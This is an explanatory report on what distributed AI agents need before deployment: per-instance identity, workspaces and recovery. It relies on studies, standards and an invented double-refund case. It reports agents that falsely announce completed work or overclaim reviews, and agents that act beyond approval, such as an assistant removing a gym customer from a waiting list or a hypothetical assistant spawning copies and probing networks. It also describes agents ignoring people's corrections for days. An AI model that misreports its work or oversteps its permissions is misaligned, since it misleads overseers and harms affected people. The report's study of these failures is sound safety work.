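# What must be in place before distributed AI agents are deployed: identity, separate workspaces and recovery

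## Why it becomes unclear who acted and what is true

An AI agent is a program that carries out a task in many steps, using a large language model (a system trained to produce text) to choose each step and ordinary software to execute it. Distributed AI agents are several such programs acting at the same time on shared systems, where each has only partial information about what the others are doing. A software company might have five agents editing the same code, and a shop might have two handling customers' complaints. When such a group makes a mistake, the people responsible for it may not know which agent made it, on whose behalf, or which of several conflicting records to trust.

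### One running agent

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., 2026), a framework prepared by the Gradient Institute for the Australian government, divides an agent into a model and two layers of software, the harness and the scaffold. The harness turns the model's text into actions, such as opening a file or calling a payment service, and returns the results to the model as text. The scaffold adds particular tools, memory and access to services. Together they run a loop in which the model plans a step, the software carries it out, and the model observes the outcome and plans again. A chatbot that answers one question and stops has no such loop, and Reid and colleagues don't count it as an agent.

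A survey of agent engineering, Feng, Xiang and colleagues' *Graph Engineering in the Era of LLM Agents* (2026), puts the same idea into a formula:

$$\mathcal{A}_i = \text{Loop}(\mathcal{F}_i, \mathcal{H}_i; s_i^t)$$

Here $\mathcal{F}_i$ is the model, $\mathcal{H}_i$ is all the software around it, and $s_i^t$ is the state of agent $i$ at time $t$, roughly what it has read, done and planned so far. The model alone doesn't determine that state, so the term agent instance refers to one running copy of a model together with its software, tools and context (the text the model can draw on at that moment). A single model can run as a thousand instances at once, and two that start with identical instructions will soon differ because they have read different things. The model's name therefore doesn't identify which agent issued a refund or deleted a file.

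Each instance acts for a principal, the person or organisation responsible for it. Each instance also has a workspace, meaning the files, data and services it can read or change.

### What makes a group of agents distributed

AI agents become a distributed group when they share state, which is data or resources that more than one of them can read or change. Running them on separate computers is not enough. Reid and colleagues count any channel through which one agent affects another as a link, including a file on a shared drive, so two agents can be linked without exchanging messages. Among the companies they consulted, deliberate coordination between agents was still rare in mid-2026, apart from coding tools that start their own worker agents. But assistants belonging to different employees could already work in the same documents, calendars and code, so an organisation can end up with distributed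 agents without planning to build them.

Feng and colleagues write such a group as

$$S^t = (\mathcal{A}^t, \mathcal{R}^t, \mathcal{E}^t, \Pi^t, \mathbf{x}^t)$$

which lists the agents, the resources they share, the outside environment, the mechanisms by which they coordinate, and the state of the system as a whole. The thing to notice is that $\mathbf{x}^t$, the state of the whole, is separate from every agent's own $s_i^t$. Taking part in the group doesn't give an agent sight of $\mathbf{x}^t$. It works from whatever it last read.

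Computer scientists have dealt with machines in this position for decades. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues, 2026) argues that groups of language-model agents share four properties with these machines. The agents are independent, in that each has its own local context and observes only part of the task, as a computer in a network has its own memory and no access to a global clock. They depend on communication, because they cannot see each other's state directly and must pass messages. They work concurrently, so one may act on old information or overwrite what another has just done. In the paper's coding experiments, agents that chose their own tasks silently overwrote each other's files. Agents are also fallible. They stall or produce wrong output, much as machines crash or return corrupted results, and other agents may build on the error.

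Records seem to become unreliable mainly because agents act at the same time. Reid and colleagues see little room for miscommunication in customer-service systems where a router agent passes a query and its entire context to a specialist agent, then plays no further part. These systems have several agents, but often only one is active at a time.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Ordinary machines exchange messages in a fixed format, but agents mostly write to each other in sentences, which leave room for interpretation, as Mieczkowski and colleagues point out. In an example from Reid and colleagues, a chatbot passes on a contractor's request for a flight to Sydney without naming the departure airport. The booking agent assumes, as it usually does, that the traveller is an executive leaving from head office, and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong city. A form with an empty airport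 field would have stopped the booking, but the sentence made sense without the airport.

The other difference is more serious and concerns how agents fail. A crashed server stops answering, which other machines can detect. An agent that has failed at its task may keep writing fluent text, including a message that the task is done. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) compared what the agent wrote at the end of 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations with the state of the database. Among the failed conversations, 45% in the airline setting and 47% in the retail setting ended with a false announcement of success, such as a refund that the database did not contain, compared with 3% in the telecom setting. The simulated customer in the telecom setting could check the state of the system independently, which may well explain the gap, though Advani wants evidence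 from more settings of that kind before calling it the cause.

Those conversations came from models such as Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, and newer models have the same problem. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked twelve models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6, to review sets of files. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent didn't touch every file, even though a single line from a file was enough to count. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, the final response either claimed a full review or didn't mention the gap. Agents seem to do somewhat better in real work, but still not well. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, checked 435 reports from actual coding sessions and found at least one unfaithful claim in 37.24% of them. That figure includes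 claims that went further than the evidence but weren't necessarily false.

When agents work in a group, one agent's report becomes the next agent's input. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent that misreports its own actions creates a false record of the system's state, and people and other agents may then base decisions on it.

Distributed computing has methods for handling machines that return wrong answers. A common one gives the same job to several machines and takes the majority result. This works best when the machines fail independently, which language models often don't. Reid and colleagues cite a study of more than 350 models by Kim and colleagues, in which two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Two instances of the same model presumably give the same wrong answer even more often.

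### A refund paid twice

The following case is invented. A shop uses two instances of the same model, A and B, to handle refunds. Both work through one service account (an account that belongs to a program rather than a person) with the name refund-bot. A customer has asked by email, and again by chat, for the return of the 80 euros paid for order 4417. A picks up the email and B picks up the chat. Within a few seconds:

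1. A reads the shop's ledger, where the refund for order 4417 stands as unpaid.
2. B reads the same line and finds the same thing.
3. A instructs the payment company to return 80 euros, and the company does so.
4. B gives the same instruction, with the same result.
5. A enters a refund of 80 euros in the ledger.
6. B enters a refund of 80 euros on the same line, and its entry replaces A's.

Neither instance malfunctioned. After step 3, B had a stale view because its context still showed the refund as unpaid when A had already paid it. The result is also not serializable, meaning that the agents could not have produced it by running one after another in any order. Whichever ran second would have found the refund paid and stopped.

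| Record | What it holds for order 4417 |
|---|---|
| Access log | Two refund instructions, both from refund-bot |
| Shop's ledger | One refund, 80 euros |
| Payment company's account | Two refunds, 160 euros in all |

A bookkeeper who notices the missing 80 euros has to find out who acted, which record is authoritative, and what the shop can still reverse.

The log is nearly useless for establishing who acted. Two entries from refund-bot could mean that A and B each paid once, that A paid twice, or that an employee borrowed the password. The shop lacks an agent identity, which is a verifiable identifier for one agent instance, tied to its principal, its permissions and its period of validity. An agent proves its identity or permissions with a credential such as a key, token or certificate, and here both instances held the same one. Reid and colleagues list shared service accounts among the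 causes of failed attribution, because investigators can't trace an action back to an accountable principal. Service accounts also suit agents poorly because, as *Towards an Agent Operating System* (2026) points out, a service account is a static identity, while an agent's goal, model and skills can change as it runs.

Separate identities would show that A and B each paid once, but not who was at fault. It isn't obvious that anyone was, since each instance did something sensible given what it had read. Reid and colleagues call harm that emerges from many individually reasonable actions diffuse causation, and say investigators can attribute it only to the participating agents as a group. Even when one step was decisive, people may disagree about which it was. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) introduces a benchmark that allows for reasonable disagreement among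 annotators about which step led to a failure, because they start from different assumptions about how the task should have gone.

Which record to trust is partly a decision. The authoritative state is the copy or record that counts as correct under the system's rules when copies disagree. The shop could have made the payment company's account authoritative for money that has left and the ledger authoritative for what customers are owed. Without a rule, the next agent to handle order 4417 will simply rely on the ledger. Reid and colleagues retell a real case from mid-2025 that shows how far this can go. In the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a chat and a file system, one agent invented a list of 93 contacts. Another, asked to look up the list, created an empty file with a matching name. Every agent that later found the file treated its existence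 as proof that the list was real, and four of them searched for the list for four days while people repeatedly told them it did not exist.

The ledger is easy to correct, but the second payment is an external effect, a change made outside the agent's own stored state. Restarting B from a checkpoint, a saved copy of its state, won't return the money. The shop needs compensation, a later action that reverses or offsets the effect, such as asking the customer to return 80 euros, and the customer may refuse. The shop would have been better off if the refund instruction had been idempotent, so that giving it twice had the same effect as giving it once. It should also have already had a recovery guarantee, a stated and tested promise about what it can restore or reverse after a failure, and how fast.

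### The same job with one agent

Suppose the shop had used one instance with its own account and workspace. Every line under that account would come from that instance. It would handle the email, pay the refund, update the ledger, and see that the refund had already been paid when it reached the chat. Reid and colleagues call finding the responsible agent "trivial" in this setting. A single trace would record all the agent's inputs, reasoning, tool calls and observations in order, and the bookkeeper could use it to check whether the agent's closing message was true.

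Even with a single agent, it can be unclear who acted and what is true, though this is rare. Employees can edit the ledger too, and a crash between the payment and the ledger entry can leave the agent with two conflicting records. *Nexus* (2026) notes that an action may take effect before a failure prevents anyone from recording its completion. If the agent then restarts, it may pay twice, even with no other agent involved.

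Whether an action can be reversed matters even when there is only one agent. *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (GovTech Review, August 2026) describes an AI assistant that changed an Australian gym's booking system to reserve classes for its user and, in the process, removed another customer from a waiting list. The user hadn't approved the removal, and the agent couldn't undo it.

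### The case for preparing first

This report tests the claim that identity, separate workspaces and recovery should come before deployment because each is hard to reconstruct after an incident. If A and B share a credential, the shop cannot tell from a log line which of them acted. The entry that B replaced is gone unless the database keeps old versions. Whether the shop can get its money back depends on terms it should have settled with the payment company beforehand.

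An investigator could probably trace one refund by matching the payment company's timestamps with session records from the model's provider. With hundreds of instances and overlapping requests, this gets slow, and the agents keep reading the wrong ledger in the meantime. Even researchers with full control of their agents have to arrange ahead of time to combine records. Smyth and colleagues had to collect the helper agents' session records, which different products stored in different ways, and add them to the main transcript before they could measure what an agent and its helpers had read.

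Official advice tends to support this view. Reid and colleagues class identity, logging and shared records as foundational controls, meaning that other controls, particularly attribution and recovery, depend on them. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate's Australian Cyber Security Centre (ASD's ACSC) and its partner agencies in four other countries, includes an appendix on prerequisites "before implementation of AI agents". This is expert judgement, though, which is weaker evidence than a comparison of organisations that prepared with those that didn't.

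The same sources also give reasons to be cautious about the claim. Reid and colleagues decline to prescribe particular controls because an organisation may reasonably accept more failures and use fewer safeguards where little harm can result. In announcing the guidance, ASD's ACSC (2026) advised organisations to deploy incrementally and keep to low-risk tasks, which would let them learn some of what is needed from early use. The claim is most plausible for agents that share state and can cause external effects that somebody will have to account for. The shop's refund agents fit this description, though it's far from clear that the shop needed two of them.

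## Deciding whether the work needs several agents

Giving a job to one agent avoids most of what went wrong with order 4417, so the first question is whether the work needs several agents. The most obvious reason to use several is speed, and the possible gain is fairly easy to estimate.

### What five agents can gain

Extra workers speed up only the part of a job that they can share. Computer engineers estimate the gain with Amdahl's law, which takes its name from the computer designer Gene Amdahl:

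$$S = \frac{1}{(1-p) + \frac{p}{s}}$$

Here $S$ is the speedup (how many times faster the job finishes), $p$ is the share of the work that can run in parallel, and $s$ is the number of processors, or in this case agents. Suppose a job takes one agent ten hours and five agents can divide half of it. That half takes one hour instead of five, and the other half still takes five, so the whole job takes six hours, a speedup of about 1.7.

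| Share that can run in parallel ($p$) | Speedup with five agents | Limit with any number of agents |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 3.6 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 2 |
| 0.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

In the last row, four extra agents save about 16% of the time. The actual saving would be smaller, because the formula leaves out the time agents spend coordinating.

Estimating $p$ requires working out which steps depend on which. The shop's refunds look almost entirely parallel because one customer's order rarely affects another's. But the two requests about order 4417 depended on each other, and the shop had no rule that kept them together.

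### Twenty subtasks, with and without a plan

Mieczkowski and colleagues tested the law on teams of one to five agents. All the agents in a team ran the same model, either Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5.2. Each team had to write twenty small Python functions for a maths library, a sales analysis or a drawing library, each function in its own file and with tests supplied. Every job came in three versions. In the highly parallel version, eighteen of the twenty functions were independent. The mixed version had a chain of ten functions, each needing the one before it, and the highly serial version had a chain of sixteen. The researchers treated these versions as $p$ = 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2, and ran each condition five times.

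In the first experiment, a script divided the subtasks in advance and gave each chain to a single agent. The speedups followed the order that Amdahl's law predicts. Highly parallel jobs gained most, at around 2.2 times, though this was still below the limit for GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash. Highly serial jobs ran only 1.13 times as fast on average and used 5.83 times as many tokens, the chunks of text by which providers usually charge.

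However, the law fits this setup only roughly, because it assumes that nothing else happens while the serial part runs. Here, the other agents could write their independent functions during that time. If all the functions took equally long, two agents could achieve a speedup of 2 on the mixed job, but the formula's maximum is 1.3. The order of the three conditions is therefore better evidence than their exact distance from the limit.

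In the second experiment, the teams were decentralised, meaning the agents divided the work among themselves. Each round, they saw a list of all twenty subtasks with their status and owner, and claimed the ones they wanted. The median speedup fell from 1.36 to 0.88, so a typical decentralised team took longer than one agent working alone.

Much of the loss came from conflicts over files. Agents edited the same file at the same time, replaced files that a teammate had finished in an earlier round, and tried to write functions before the ones they depended on existed. This happened even though the software blocked edits to any file another agent was holding. Decentralised teams failed a median of 19 tests, compared with 4 for teams with assigned work. In one run, three Gemini agents all claimed the first subtask in the first round. One planned to round numbers to two decimal places and another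 to three.

Decentralised teams also sent more messages, and the number grew with team size. They had more rounds in which an agent sent messages but completed nothing. One Claude agent repeated for thirteen rounds that it was blocked on a subtask, while the code for the next eleven subtasks was already written. Larger teams also used more tokens but weren't faster.

Decentralised teams, where a faster agent could pick up unclaimed work, coped better with slow agents. The slowest agent in a round typically finished 1.42 seconds behind the average, compared with 2.64 seconds when work was assigned in advance. These delays were short because the functions were small. With subtasks that take an hour, being able to reassign work could save much more time.

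The comparison probably favours decentralised teams in one respect, because the researchers excluded runs that repeatedly failed to finish within the permitted number of rounds. Runs that didn't finish were restarted, and all 91 restarts were in the decentralised condition. A run also counted as finished if the agents merely reported every subtask complete, which is a weak standard given how often agents overclaim.

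The comparison also overstates the benefit of central control, because the coordinator was an ordinary script that had the correct dependencies from the start. An agent in the same role would have to spend tokens working them out and would sometimes get them wrong. The experiments support making a sound plan before the agents start, but not necessarily putting an agent in charge.

### How often coordination goes wrong in practice

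Small coding exercises can't show how common such problems are in fuller systems. For *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025), Cemri, Pan and colleagues collected 1,642 traces (complete records of runs) from seven open-source frameworks working on coding, maths and general assistant tasks. Between 41% and 86.7% of runs failed, depending on the system.

To find out why, six experts read 150 traces, averaging more than 15,000 lines each, without a predefined list of causes. They identified 14 types of failure, which form the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST). Three annotators then labelled small batches of traces separately and revised the definitions until their agreement reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. OpenAI's o1 model labelled the full set, and its agreement with the human experts was 0.77.

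*Token Coherence* (Parakhin, 2026) attributes 44.2% of the failures to system design and 32.3% to misalignment between agents, which leaves about a quarter for poor checking of results. Some of the system-design failures can also occur with a single agent, such as repeating a step (15.7%) and not recognising that the task is complete (12.4%). Because the dataset contains only multi-agent runs, it can't show how many of the failures a single agent would have avoided.

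Cemri and colleagues found more direct evidence that structure matters when they modified ChatDev, a framework whose agents play the staff of a software company. One agent sometimes ended a discussion without the consent of the chief executive agent. Giving the chief executive the final say raised the success rate by 9.4%.

The failure rates are out of date because most of the runs used GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet or weaker models. The types of failure may stay relevant for longer, and 150 traces were probably enough to find the main ones. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, a 2026 analysis of 3,211 failed runs, found every broad category in its own taxonomy in a sample of 50, though rare types took far larger samples to find. The labels on individual runs are less reliable, because *MAESTRO* (2026) found that model judges given the same material can disagree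 about why a run failed.

MAST also has no category for some failures that matter to anyone deploying distributed agents, those that arise only when agents have different principals or keep private state. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) points out that MAST's traces came from systems whose agents shared a workspace and an orchestrator (a component that directs the others). *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) classified failures reported on the code-sharing site GitHub and found that 63% belonged to types with no counterpart in MAST, although MAST made finer distinctions among failures of coordination between agents.

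*Understanding Issues, Causes and Solutions in Open-Source LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Rehman, Kashif and colleagues, 2026) also uses data from GitHub, and examines what developers and users report rather than what happens in a benchmark run. The researchers gathered 22,848 closed issues (reports that a project has dealt with or dismissed) from 21 projects. A DeepSeek model picked out 2,335 that seemed to concern several agents working together, and manual review cut these to 944. The researchers sorted those by problem, cause and solution.

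Orchestration and execution was the largest category, with 22.0% of the issues. Its most common complaint, with 62 cases, was that agents failed to coordinate or hand over a task properly. Memory and state came next with 14.7%, including 42 cases of lost context and 36 in which agents had inconsistent versions of the state. In one project, the software failed to combine updates from agents running in parallel, so some of their contributions were missing from the final record, much as A's entry was lost from the shop's ledger.

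These percentages are shares of reported issues and don't measure how often a running system fails. A framework that rarely fails could produce the same percentages as one that hardly works. More than an eighth of the issues were requests for new features. One author did most of the labeling, and others reviewed it. The filter may also have missed many relevant issues. In a pilot, two researchers judged 102 of 500 randomly chosen issues to be about multi-agent problems, and at that rate the filter should have found more than 4,600 in the full set.

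Security made up only 0.3% of the issues, but that is no reason to worry less about identity. Developers file issues when software malfunctions, and a shared account like refund-bot works normally until someone needs to know who used it.

### One agent, a coordinator, or neither

One agent is the better choice when most steps depend on earlier ones, for the quality of the results as well as for speed. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of team on six benchmarks, using models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. On planning tasks where each step constrained the next, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse than the single agent. The paper attributes this to coordination, which used up part of a fixed computing budget and left less for reasoning.

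A single agent is also easier to assess. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* lists six ways in which groups of agents fail, including misunderstood messages and agents that reinforce each other's errors (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025). Only one of the six, the agent's own unreliability, applies to an agent working alone.

One agent may not be enough if a job involves more material than fits in its context, or if there are too many customers for it to serve. Getting a second opinion is a weaker reason to add agents, at least if the second agent is a copy of the first, because copies tend to make the same mistakes.

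Using several agents under a coordinator makes sense when the job splits into parts that can be described beforehand. The coordinator needs only one line of communication to each agent, whereas five agents that all talk to each other directly need ten lines, and twenty need 190. The coordinator can also decide who may change what. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, teams of independent agents amplified errors 17.2 times because nothing checked one agent's mistakes before they reached the final output.

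A coordinator is also a single point of failure. If it divides the task badly or picks the wrong specialist, the agents below it generally can't see enough of the whole task to detect the mistake, according to the Gradient Institute's 2025 report. A coordinator can also be expensive. Parakhin calculates that sending an 8,192-token plan to five agents at each of fifty steps uses 2,048,000 tokens, mostly for text that hasn't changed. Where the rule for dividing the work is simple enough, ordinary software can apply it more cheaply and without deviating from it.

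The case for agents that coordinate themselves is narrower. It is strongest for open-ended searches, where nobody knows in advance which direction will succeed and several agents can try different ones. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, decentralised teams did 9.2% better on web navigation. Decentralised teams also suit work in which some parts take unpredictably long. Their drawbacks are the overwritten files and idle messages, and the risk that discussion makes the answer worse. In a forecasting case from *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), agents that criticised each other's views abandoned a correct minority opinion. A fixed sequence of agents also went wrong in another case, when later agents didn't check whether the earlier evidence had any substance.

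Organisations that ended up with this arrangement without planning to can still decide what each assistant may change and whether two of them need to write to the same record.

If one agent can keep up with the complaints, the shop should use one. If it needs two, a few lines of ordinary code could send everything about an order to the same agent, whether the customer wrote by email or by chat. The agents would then have no reason to negotiate over who handles what, although they would still share a ledger and an account with the payment company.

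## Giving each running agent its own identity

Even if the shop sends every message about an order to the same agent, A and B will both still instruct the payment company under the shared name refund-bot. Each needs its own identity, and the shop first has to decide what that identity refers to, because "the refund agent" could mean several things.

### What an identifier can refer to

Suppose the shop runs fifty instances of its refund agent during the December rush, all with the same model and instructions. Most available identifiers can't distinguish one instance from another.

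| Identifier for | What it can distinguish | What it can't distinguish |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Instances from before and after a model upgrade | Any of the fifty from the others |
| Configured agent (model, instructions and tools) | The refund agent from the agent that orders stock | Any of the fifty from the others |
| Running instance | Each of the fifty | Two conversations that one instance handles |
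| Session (one conversation or task) | The email about order 4417 from the chat about it | Whether one instance or two handled them |
| Role | Refund work from other work | Which instance or employee did the work |
| Owner | The shop's agents from another company's | Any of the fifty from the others |

The configuration identifies an agent more precisely than the model does, but it can change at any time. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a survey of standards and products, finds most agent identity weaknesses in the configuration. An attacker can insert new instructions or steal credentials without changing the model.

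To find out which agent acted, the shop needs an identifier for each running instance. If a new model version turns out to miscalculate refunds, the shop also has to know which instances ran it. A useful identity therefore names one instance and lists its model version, configuration, role and owner. Session numbers can go in the log.

Established standards don't always separate a program from its running copies. *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (Flanagan, 2026) describes a discussion of this at a meeting of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards. The discussion concerned OAuth, a standard that lets one program use another service with limited permissions and without the user's password. People who work with OAuth's client identifiers haven't always been clear about whether they mean a piece of software or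 one instance of it.

### Copies, restarts and forks

Identifying agents by instance works well for finding out who acted, but may work poorly for assigning responsibility. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine a person who lets an AI assistant speed up the home internet connection. The assistant starts seventeen copies of itself, consults another company's model and sends small open-source agents to probe nearby networks. Three months later the FBI arrives because the home network has been using a defence contractor's network. The small agents no longer exist, and nobody claims the instance that approved the connection.

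The paper, by two law professors and a philosopher, separates the problems of thin and thick identity. Thin identity links each action to a human who can answer for it. Thick identity divides AI systems into lasting units with coherent goals, so that the law could penalise the unit that misbehaved.

Thick identity is much harder because the right unit depends on goals. The paper illustrates this with twins, Anna and Betty. Whenever either behaves badly, Anna gets the blame. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna won't deter Betty. If each twin is content as long as one of them succeeds, Anna will willingly confess to whatever Betty did, and only punishing both will work. With AI agents, nobody can reliably tell which situation applies. Copies of an agent may share a goal or compete, and two instances can behave alike while pursuing different goals. An agent may also keep running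 while its model, instructions and memory change one after another, with no obvious point at which it becomes a different agent.

Arbel and colleagues propose to avoid these questions with an "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, a registered legal entity that humans own and AI systems run. The owner gives a managing AI a private key, a secret code for signing actions. The manager can use it to issue tokens with narrower permissions, so that one instance may look at network settings and another may spend up to $100. A public registry holds the owner's name and the public keys, which a bank can use to check a signature. In law, anything signed with the A-corp's key or tokens would be the A-corp's own act, so it couldn't argue that a subordinate agent had exceeded its instructions.

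The scheme handles restarts well. If a refund agent crashes and its replacement presents a valid token, the same entity remains responsible, so nobody has to decide whether the replacement is "the same" agent.

If the shop copies a running instance, each copy must receive a new token, as the seventeen do in the paper's example. If the token were copied too, a signature would still identify the A-corp but would no longer show which copy acted.

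Forking an agent produces two agents that share a history up to that moment and then diverge. Either could claim to be the original, but the A-corp makes that claim legally irrelevant. The manager still has to divide the original's permissions between them, because if each fork receives a new token for $100, together they can spend $200 instead of $100.

The weak point is a copy that escapes or is stolen. Without a key, it couldn't act for any A-corp, and Arbel and colleagues expect it to have trouble buying computing power. But sellers would have to check credentials for this to stop it. Arbel and colleagues expect voluntary adoption to fall short, partly because some sellers would rather not know whom they are dealing with, and they call for legal mandates. If a thief takes the key as well, the thief's actions count as the A-corp's until somebody revokes the key.

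The paper predicts that thick identity will emerge from competition. Managing agents would give broad permissions only to agents that share their goals, and A-corps that chose badly would run out of money. This prediction concerns agents that control property over long periods, and it's hard to see how it would apply to the shop's refund agents, which own nothing a court could take. Thin identity needs much less. The signing technology is mature, and a company can use the same arrangement internally, without any new law, by giving every instance its own key and recording who is responsible for it.

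### From registration to retirement

Large computer systems already give identities to running programs, which engineers call workloads. A common way is SPIFFE, the Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone. SPIFFE defines the form of the identity, and SPIRE is software that issues it. A concept paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), lists SPIFFE and SPIRE as one way to identify agents. If the shop used them to identify instance A, the identity would go through six stages.

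1. **Registration.** An administrator enters a name for A on the SPIRE server, with the conditions a program must meet to receive it, such as the machine it runs on and the software image it started from. SPIFFE doesn't require a named owner, so the shop should keep its own register of who answers for A, which model and instructions A uses, and when its job ends.
2. **Proof of where A runs.** A SPIRE helper program on each machine first proves to the server which machine it is on, for example with a document that the cloud provider has signed. When A asks for its identity, the helper gets details of the requesting program from the operating system and compares them with the registered conditions. A needs no password for this, so there is none to steal.
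3. **Issue.** A receives a certificate with its name and a matching private key. To connect to the ledger, A signs with the private key, and the ledger checks the signature against the certificate. By default, the certificate lasts one hour.
4. **Renewal.** The helper fetches a new certificate before the old one expires. If A restarts, it has to pass the check again. A thief who copies the certificate and key can use them only until they expire.
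5. **Revocation.** To cut off A alone, the administrator deletes A's entry. The other forty-nine instances have their own entries and keep working.
6. **Retirement.** When the job ends, the shop deletes the entry and any tokens A holds for outside services. It keeps A's name and owner on file and never reuses the name, since old log entries would otherwise become ambiguous.

The first stage can fail to distinguish between agents, because a workload in SPIFFE can include several running copies that do the same job. Fifty refund agents could easily receive fifty certificates that all carry the same name. Otsuka and colleagues describe workload identity as the level that distinguishes such copies, but this works only if the administrator gives each copy its own name and a condition that no other copy meets. That condition could be a unique label on the copy's container (the isolated package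 in which a program runs).

Revocation also leaves a gap, because deleting the entry prevents renewal but A's current certificate stays valid until it expires, up to an hour later. An agent could pay many refunds in that time. The shop should therefore also stop the process and set the ledger to reject A's name immediately. Shorter certificate lifetimes narrow the gap but make the agents more dependent on the server. With five-minute certificates, a ten-minute server outage would leave every agent without a valid identity.

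If the payment company doesn't accept the shop's certificates, the shop can put a small program, called a gateway, between the agents and the payment company. When A makes a request, the gateway checks A's certificate, records which instance made the request, and forwards the request under the shop's account. The shop can then tell A's requests from B's, even though the payment company still sees a single customer.

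### Shared accounts, borrowed accounts and separate identities

Most organisations use something simpler than a separate identity for each agent. According to figures cited by Otsuka and colleagues, 45.6% of organisations run agents on shared API keys (fixed codes that give a program access to a service), while only 21.9% treat agents as having their own identities. Some agents use the account of the employee they work for.

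| | Shared service account | Employee's account | Identity per instance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name in the log | refund-bot | The employee | The instance |
| Permissions | Whatever any agent on the account needs | Whatever the employee may do | What that instance's task needs |
| Effect of cutting off one agent | All agents on the account stop | The employee loses access too | The others keep working |
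| Effort | Little | Almost none | Registration, certificates and upkeep |

An employee's account is probably the worst choice for an agent that moves money. If the agent pays a refund, the log records the employee as the payer, and an employee who did pay a refund can blame the agent. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post from August 2026, warns that agents on local user accounts can impersonate the user and act with all of that user's access. It says many developers will keep running agents on their own machines, and suggests confining those agents to a sandbox, a closed-off environment that limits what they can reach.

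A shared key doesn't prove identity, because anyone who obtains it can use it, and NIST notes that people often leave keys unprotected in configuration files and logs. One technical remedy, Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession, ties a token to a private key so that a thief who has only the token can't use it.

A service account that only one instance uses can serve as that instance's identity, though such accounts often have passwords that last too long. Guidance from ASD's ACSC and its partner agencies recommends a distinct identity for every agent, according to Enterprise Security Tech.

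### Whether workload identity is enough

NIST has moved from asking questions towards setting out principles during 2026, but it hasn't yet published a practical guide. The February concept paper asks what information an agent's identity must include, whether that identity should expire when a task ends, and how to issue and revoke keys. Booth and colleagues limit the first project to agents inside an organisation, which has more control over them and the systems they use, and leave agents from untrusted outside sources for later.

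The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). The August post drew on those responses, and in September NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting access tokens from misuse. In October, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) set out ten principles. Under these, each agent has an accountable identity that is separate from the people and systems it works for and traceable to whoever launched it. Its access is minimal, temporary and revocable. NIST concedes that current standards and technology don't fully meet every principle, according to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*.

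The August post argues for building on existing standards. Shared passwords, permanent keys and excessive permissions are old problems that SPIFFE and OAuth already help with, and new standards can add what agents need. Companies also know how to run SPIFFE and OAuth, which is an important advantage over a research prototype.

Otsuka and colleagues disagree. They rate SPIFFE as ready for production, but only for authentication, which means proving which program is making a request. In their words, it "authenticates the container and not the content". The same model can respond differently to the same input, so a credential that shows what an agent is can't guarantee what it will do. They conclude that agents need an identity system designed from first principles. Some commenters on NIST's post made similar objections. One, from a company called Hushmesh, argued that anyone who accepts an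 agent's identity must also trust the infrastructure, staff and key management of the organisation that runs it, and that these dependencies accumulate when agents from several organisations work together. Hushmesh is developing its own alternative, so it has an interest in making this argument.

*Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) points out that SPIFFE can confirm which container is running but not which model, so somebody could secretly swap the model while the agent kept its reputation. The paper's framework adds a fingerprint of the model and another of its behaviour over time, which should reveal a swap.

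The gap is real, but the fingerprints may be hard to use. If the shop runs the model on its own machines, it can include the model file in the software image that SPIRE checks. If it rents the model from a provider, it never receives the weights (the numbers that a model learns in training), so it can't compute their fingerprint. Behaviour is a weaker test because it varies even when the model stays the same, and a change could come from new instructions or an unusual batch of customers.

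Much of this dispute is about how much the word "identity" should cover. Workload identity can solve the shop's first problem, which was that it couldn't tell whether A or B gave an instruction. It can't show that A is running the model its owner approved, or that A will behave well. The shop needs other checks for those, but it has no reason to wait for a new identity system before giving A and B separate names.

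### Identifiers without a central issuer

Unlike SPIFFE, a decentralised identifier (DID) does not rely on an issuer that everyone in the system trusts. The holder generates a pair of keys, derives the identifier from the public key, and proves control of the identifier by signing with the private key. Other parties look up the public key in a shared registry, often a blockchain (a record that many computers maintain jointly).

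Ramil and colleagues argue that only identifiers of this kind suit agents that people can fork, clone or retire within moments, across platforms that don't trust each other and have no common registrar. In a comment to NIST, astral100 (2026) called the project's focus on company systems well-founded but asked NIST to add DIDs for agents on open networks.

If two agents both have DIDs, they can check each other's signatures even when their owners have no contract, no shared authority and no common registrar. This is a better reason to use DIDs than the speed of cloning, which seems a weak one because a SPIRE server also issues certificates automatically.

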